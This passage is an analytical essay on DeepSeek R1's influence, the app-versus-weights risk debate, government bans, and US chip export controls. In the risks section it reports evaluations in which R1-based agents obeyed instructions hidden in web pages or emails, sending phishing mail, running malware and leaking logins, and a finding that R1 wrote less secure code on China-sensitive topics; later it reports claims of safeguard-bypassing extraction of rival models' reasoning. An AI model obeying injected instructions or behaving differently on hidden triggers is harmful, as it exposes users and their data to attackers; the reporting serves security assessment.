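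Chinese rivals published several strong models in the months after R1, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family in April 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July. DeepSeek did not start the practice, since Alibaba had been publishing weights long before R1. Baidu's change of policy is better evidence of DeepSeek's influence. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for closed models in 2024, but the company announced an open release within weeks of R1 and delivered it in June 2025.

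R1 also had an effect at OpenAI. On 31 January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that open source was not the company's highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

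In its safety testing for gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, a harder test than switching off the server-side filters. It then compared the result with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, and concluded that gpt-oss would not push the frontier of dangerous ability much further. DeepSeek's weights were therefore part of the baseline that OpenAI used to justify publishing its own.

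### Risks of the app and risks in the weights

Many warnings about DeepSeek concern its hosted service. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the service sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government designates as a Chinese military company. Confino (2025) reported similar concerns about links to China Mobile, a carrier US regulators barred in 2019. These concerns don't apply to a person who runs R1 on a disconnected computer, because no data reaches DeepSeek.

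Other problems come with the download:

| Risk | DeepSeek's app | R1 on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and account details reach China | Yes | No |
| Security flaws in the phone app | Yes | No |
| Politically slanted answers | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| Weak refusals | Yes, with some filtering | Yes |
| Easy for attackers to hijack as an agent | Yes | Yes, unless the user adds protection |

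The slant is measurable but not large. In CAISI's tests, V3.1 echoed misleading Chinese state narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

Hijacking is the more serious problem for most businesses. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may read a web page or email in which an attacker has hidden instructions. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. In its simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. Running the model locally keeps DeepSeek from seeing the data, but a hijacked agent may still send it to someone else.

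The usual file formats for weights hold no program code, so they are unlikely to carry an ordinary virus. Hidden flaws are harder to rule out, because a model could have learned to behave badly in particular circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than sabotage.

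### The Hawley bill and the government bans

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the broadest US response on 29 January 2025. His bill would ban the import of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. On a plain reading, an American who downloaded R1 would be importing it. Hawley justified the bill by pointing to the money and data flowing to Chinese AI. That justification applies much better to DeepSeek's app than to the weights, because someone who downloads R1 pays DeepSeek nothing and sends it no prompts.

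The proposed ban would also do little to prevent misuse, because copies of R1 were already on American computers and criminals could get more from abroad. The companies and university researchers who find the model's flaws would be the most likely to obey it. Congress has not enacted the ban. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* noted in October 2026 that DeepSeek faced no nationwide prohibition.

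Governments have mostly restricted their own use of DeepSeek. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, lists bans or warnings in Australia, Italy, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic. It also lists the US Navy, but TechSpot reports that the Navy was applying an existing rule that also covered ChatGPT.

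Among US states, Texas, New York and Virginia issued early orders against DeepSeek. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) announced Virginia's order, and Inside Global Tech (2025) describes bills for similar bans in Georgia and Kansas. Congress later barred DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, summarises that ban as covering the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service, which fits the hosted product.

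The Department of Homeland Security went further in an order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems or private use. Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published.

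Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted service: servers in China, the collection of personal information and flaws in the iPhone app. Its recommended interim steps, such as monitoring traffic leaving the agency, also address risks from the service. The department adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites for this is about the app. According to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a reading of the text by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, the department did not cite either of CAISI's evaluations, use the word "weights" or define "implementations".

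The department's fears about Chinese servers do not justify removing a product that runs R1 on an American company's machines. CAISI's hijacking results are a better argument and could justify it, since an agent that obeys hidden instructions is a hazard on any server. But those results date from 2025 and concern models that DeepSeek has replaced. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so a department relying on this evidence should first test the newer models for hijacking.

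The order does not define "developed using." It clearly covers a chatbot that runs R1. It is less clear whether it covers a model that another company trained on R1's answers, which contains none of DeepSeek's weights, or ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Read literally, the phrase could cover both.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products will be hard to track. R1's MIT License adds to the difficulty because its notice rule applies only when someone distributes a copy. A vendor that runs a modified R1 on its own servers gives its customers no copy, so the licence does not oblige it to tell them which model they are using. Agencies will have to ask their suppliers, and some suppliers may not know which models their subcontractors built on.

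## The dispute over whether US chip export controls work

Shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell nearly 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value that day, according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025). Fortune reported that shares in TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%, and shares in ASML, which supplies TSMC's machines, fell nearly 8%. Investors seemed to fear that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

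In Washington the argument was about policy. Since October 2022 the US has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and many commentators took R1 as proof that these controls had failed:

1. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1.
2. DeepSeek made it with few chips, and weaker ones than US companies use.
3. So denying China chips does not hold back its AI.

Nvidia's share price is poor evidence for this. DeepSeek had published its low training cost a month earlier without causing a crash. By March, the shares had recovered most of their loss, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and the four largest buyers of data-centre equipment planned to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024.

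R1's scores support the claim that it came close to o1, at least in mathematics and competitive programming. The claim about chips is harder to assess because it conflates the chips DeepSeek used for one model with the chips it owned.

### What DeepSeek spent and how many chips it had

The famous figure of $5.6 million is the training cost of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours that Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek gave a separate figure for R1 only in September 2025, in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper:

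| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figure leaves out a pilot on a smaller model. Neither includes salaries or the cost of buying chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the V3 figure to one item on a product's bill of materials. Readers were mostly to blame for the misunderstanding, because DeepSeek had stated the main exclusions plainly.

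The chip-hours themselves are plausible. By the rule of thumb used earlier for China's draft thresholds, V3's main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ computing operations. Dividing by the reported hours, converted to seconds, gives the speed of each chip:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3600} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations per second}$$

That is about a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision and about a sixth of its rated speed at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither rate is suspiciously high. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) also concludes that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s, though the university's researchers could not confirm which chips the company used.

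V3's training compute looks especially low beside that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta needed 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, about 11 times as many hours as V3 took, for a model that was no stronger. But nearly all of that gap comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token. V3 uses 37 billion per token and Llama uses all 405 billion, also about 11 times as many. Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts models years earlier. The comparison favors DeepSeek because Meta chose a design that needs more computation.

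DeepSeek also had far more chips than it used for V3. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips with its parent, High-Flyer: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and H20s, a later model made for China. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total. The estimate rests on anonymous industry sources, and some people changed the details when they repeated it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic at first described the chips as 50,000 H100s and later corrected himself, while other analysts wrote of 50,000 H800s.

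V3's training cluster had 2,048 chips, about 4% of that total. It is fair to say that the training run used few chips, but probably not that the company had few.

### The H800 and the gap in the first controls

The first US rule, issued in October 2022, banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had slower links, so the rule did not cover it.

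According to CSIS, former officials said the government had recognised the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban sales of the H800 until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, although not all of that was for AI chips. Companies that had bought H800s before the ban could keep using them. If DeepSeek's account is true, it trained V3 and R1 on chips that Nvidia had sold lawfully.

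Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang (2025), in *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, argue that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. This is persuasive, because the 2022 rule still let the chips through to China. R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule failed, but not evidence of what happens when China has to do without the chips.

### The case for the controls

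Amodei published the best-known defence of the controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, about a week after R1's release. He runs a DeepSeek competitor and had already called for stricter controls, so his numbers are worth checking.

Amodei first argues that V3 cost about what anyone following the field should have expected. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. He also judges V3 to be weaker than the leading US models of a year earlier, which he counts as another twofold reduction in expected cost. An ordinary model of V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those US models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though Amodei declined to give an exact figure.

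V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million (8 × $5.6 million). CSIS cites a lower estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, that better algorithms and designs cut computing needs threefold a year, which would put the threshold at about $33 million. Without Sonnet's exact cost, it is unclear whether V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it, but in either case DeepSeek did not do for $6 million what had cost US companies billions.

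Amodei's second claim is that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it much harder to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the controls were never meant to stop a company with tens of thousands of chips from training a model like R1.

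Heim and Huang add that export controls affect a single training run less than a company's other uses of computing power. They write that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to serve users and need more for failed experiments and for generating training data. DeepSeek probably needed a lot of computing power to develop its efficient methods, so its efficiency does not show that a company starting with few chips could have done the same.

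DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users after R1 became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS attributes the halt to a lack of chips. The halt is weak evidence of a chip shortage, since US companies with many more chips have also had outages during surges in demand.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave better evidence in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. He said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He said this six months before R1's release, so he was not taking a side in the dispute it caused.

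Liang also estimated that Chinese companies need up to four times the computing power to get the same results. In the passage Heim and Huang quote, he attributed half of this gap to getting less out of each piece of training data, which mainly reflects a shortage of know-how. His remark therefore does not fully support CSIS's reading of the gap as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s.

### What the critics get right

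Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who can't buy unlimited computing power have to use what they have efficiently. Some of V3's design fits this account. DeepSeek had chips compute and exchange data at the same time during training, and it avoided a common way of splitting a model across chips that requires especially heavy data transfer between them. Both techniques are most valuable when the links between chips are slow, as they are on the H800. CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model* also says that limits on computing power probably prompted some of the company's innovations.

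Other parts of the design are harder to attribute to the export controls. DeepSeek's method for storing less in memory during a conversation cuts the amount a model needs by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues, which saves money on any chip. CSIS points out that every leading company was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed because it is an advantage in high-speed trading.

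The Brookings argument also has a gap. Scarcity may make engineers more inventive without making them better off, and a company with the same efficient methods and more chips would do better. DeepSeek published its methods, so US companies can now use them on larger clusters.

Brookings has a stronger argument about Chinese chipmaking. If Nvidia can't sell to China, Chinese AI companies have a reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. CSIS, which favours the controls, concedes that they can at best slow this down. In February 2025 Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies was aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

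Open weights create a further difficulty for the controls, because a shortage of chips limits how many people DeepSeek can serve but not how many can run R1 elsewhere. CSIS reports that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose after R1's release as customers set up DeepSeek's models there. In effect, other companies supplied the computing power that DeepSeek lacked. Chinese developers can also use weights and papers published abroad. They can download Meta's models, for example, without buying a chip.

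### Smuggled chips and copied answers

DeepSeek has been accused of using smuggled chips and of training on the outputs of US models. Either allegation, if true, would change what R1 shows about whether the export controls work.

China has a black market in chips. CSIS cites reporting on eight networks smuggling H100s, each of which offered evidence of completed sales worth more than $100 million. The evidence about DeepSeek is thinner. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began, and Nvidia replied that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had made a similar allegation in April, citing reports of tens of thousands of restricted chips.

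DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used A100s, another banned chip, for R1's pilot. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before any restrictions, so their use isn't evidence of smuggling. Still, DeepSeek would have good reason to hide illegal purchases, and researchers can't reliably tell from a finished model which chips it was trained on. It seems quite possible that DeepSeek owned smuggled H100s but trained V3 on H800s, as it says.

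OpenAI was the first to make the distillation allegation, telling *The New York Times* on 29 January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models could have picked up the name from the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's web training data, without anyone copying on purpose.

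The House committee went further and said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It relied on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Such extraction would be much better evidence, because o1 normally hides its reasoning from users, but OpenAI has not published the records that would let outsiders check the claim.

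DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In *Scientific American*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The best argument for DeepSeek came from Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, who could not be certain but noted that other laboratories had got strong results with DeepSeek's method, so it had no need to copy. But the denial covers only reasoning examples, and R1 was also trained on V3's fine-tuning data for tasks such as writing.

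In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, some designed to draw out its reasoning. Anthropic said it had identified DeepSeek from internet addresses and data about the requests. By comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples. The accusation is more specific than OpenAI's, but it came a year after R1 and provides little information about how DeepSeek trained that model.

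Neither allegation, if true, would settle the dispute over the controls. Smuggled H100s would show that enforcement was poor, but also that DeepSeek wanted better chips badly enough to break the law. Distillation would mean that R1 depended partly on American computing power, which would weaken the claim that few chips are enough. It would also mean that a rival can get some of the benefit of US chips through an ordinary API, which no chip rule prevents.

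### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The defenders said in early 2025 that the controls needed time, so the record since then is a fairer test than R1, though changes in US policy have complicated it. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rule. The chip is poor for training models but good for running them because it has fast memory. The US began to require licences for it in April 2025 and agreed in July to grant them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Amodei had defended a policy of steadily closing loopholes, which the US did not follow. These reversals therefore support neither side and make any later result harder to attribute to the controls.

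DeepSeek's own statements continue to support defenders of the controls. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to training it with less computing power than its leading rivals used. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from Liang's meeting with investors, likewise describes a company working within hardware limits. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

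Huawei's progress, so far mostly in running models, supports the critics. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. By June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei chips had been used to refine a DeepSeek model, though Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* then reported that DeepSeek was helping Huawei design future chips, the kind of partnership critics had expected the controls to encourage.

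DeepInfer, which DeepSeek released on 1 December 2026, works on Huawei's Ascend 950 as well as on Nvidia chips. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article for the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports that Ascend chips already handle large-scale traffic for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek says each chip brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) of revenue an hour at off-peak prices, but this doesn't show whether the chips are cheaper to run than Nvidia's. If the traffic is as heavy as DeepSeek says, it somewhat weakens Heim and Huang's point about serving users, but not their point about training, because running a finished model demands less of a chip than training one.

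The size of DeepSeek's lag behind the US is the most direct measure of the controls' effect, although the available estimates use different methods:

| DeepSeek model | Released | US models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its contemporaries | 7–10 months (Amodei) |
| R1 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | 1–4 months (from the release dates of o1's full and preview versions) |
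| V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 months (CAISI) |

R1's short lag behind US models is the figure that best supports the critics of export controls. Amodei and Patel and colleagues both said at the time that the lag would not stay short. Training models to reason was new, so a small amount of computing power produced large gains, and they expected the gap to widen once companies began spending heavily on this training. V4 Pro's longer lag is consistent with that prediction.

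The comparison between V3 and V4 Pro gives the defenders less support. DeepSeek was about as far behind in April 2026 as in December 2024, although Amodei had expected the controls to greatly widen the gap in computing power. DeepSeek may have kept its lag from growing partly by using chips that the controls were supposed to block. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The official gave no public evidence. The true lag may also be longer than the one in the table, because US companies keep their strongest models private for a time.

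Nobody knows how far DeepSeek would trail the US if it could buy any chip it wanted, but Liang evidently thought the gap would be smaller. The record so far suggests that the controls have made DeepSeek's work slower and more expensive but have not kept it as much as a year behind. Huawei's training chips should be a better test than R1 was. If DeepSeek trains a flagship model on them and stays within eight months of the US, critics of the controls will have much stronger evidence that China can do without Nvidia.
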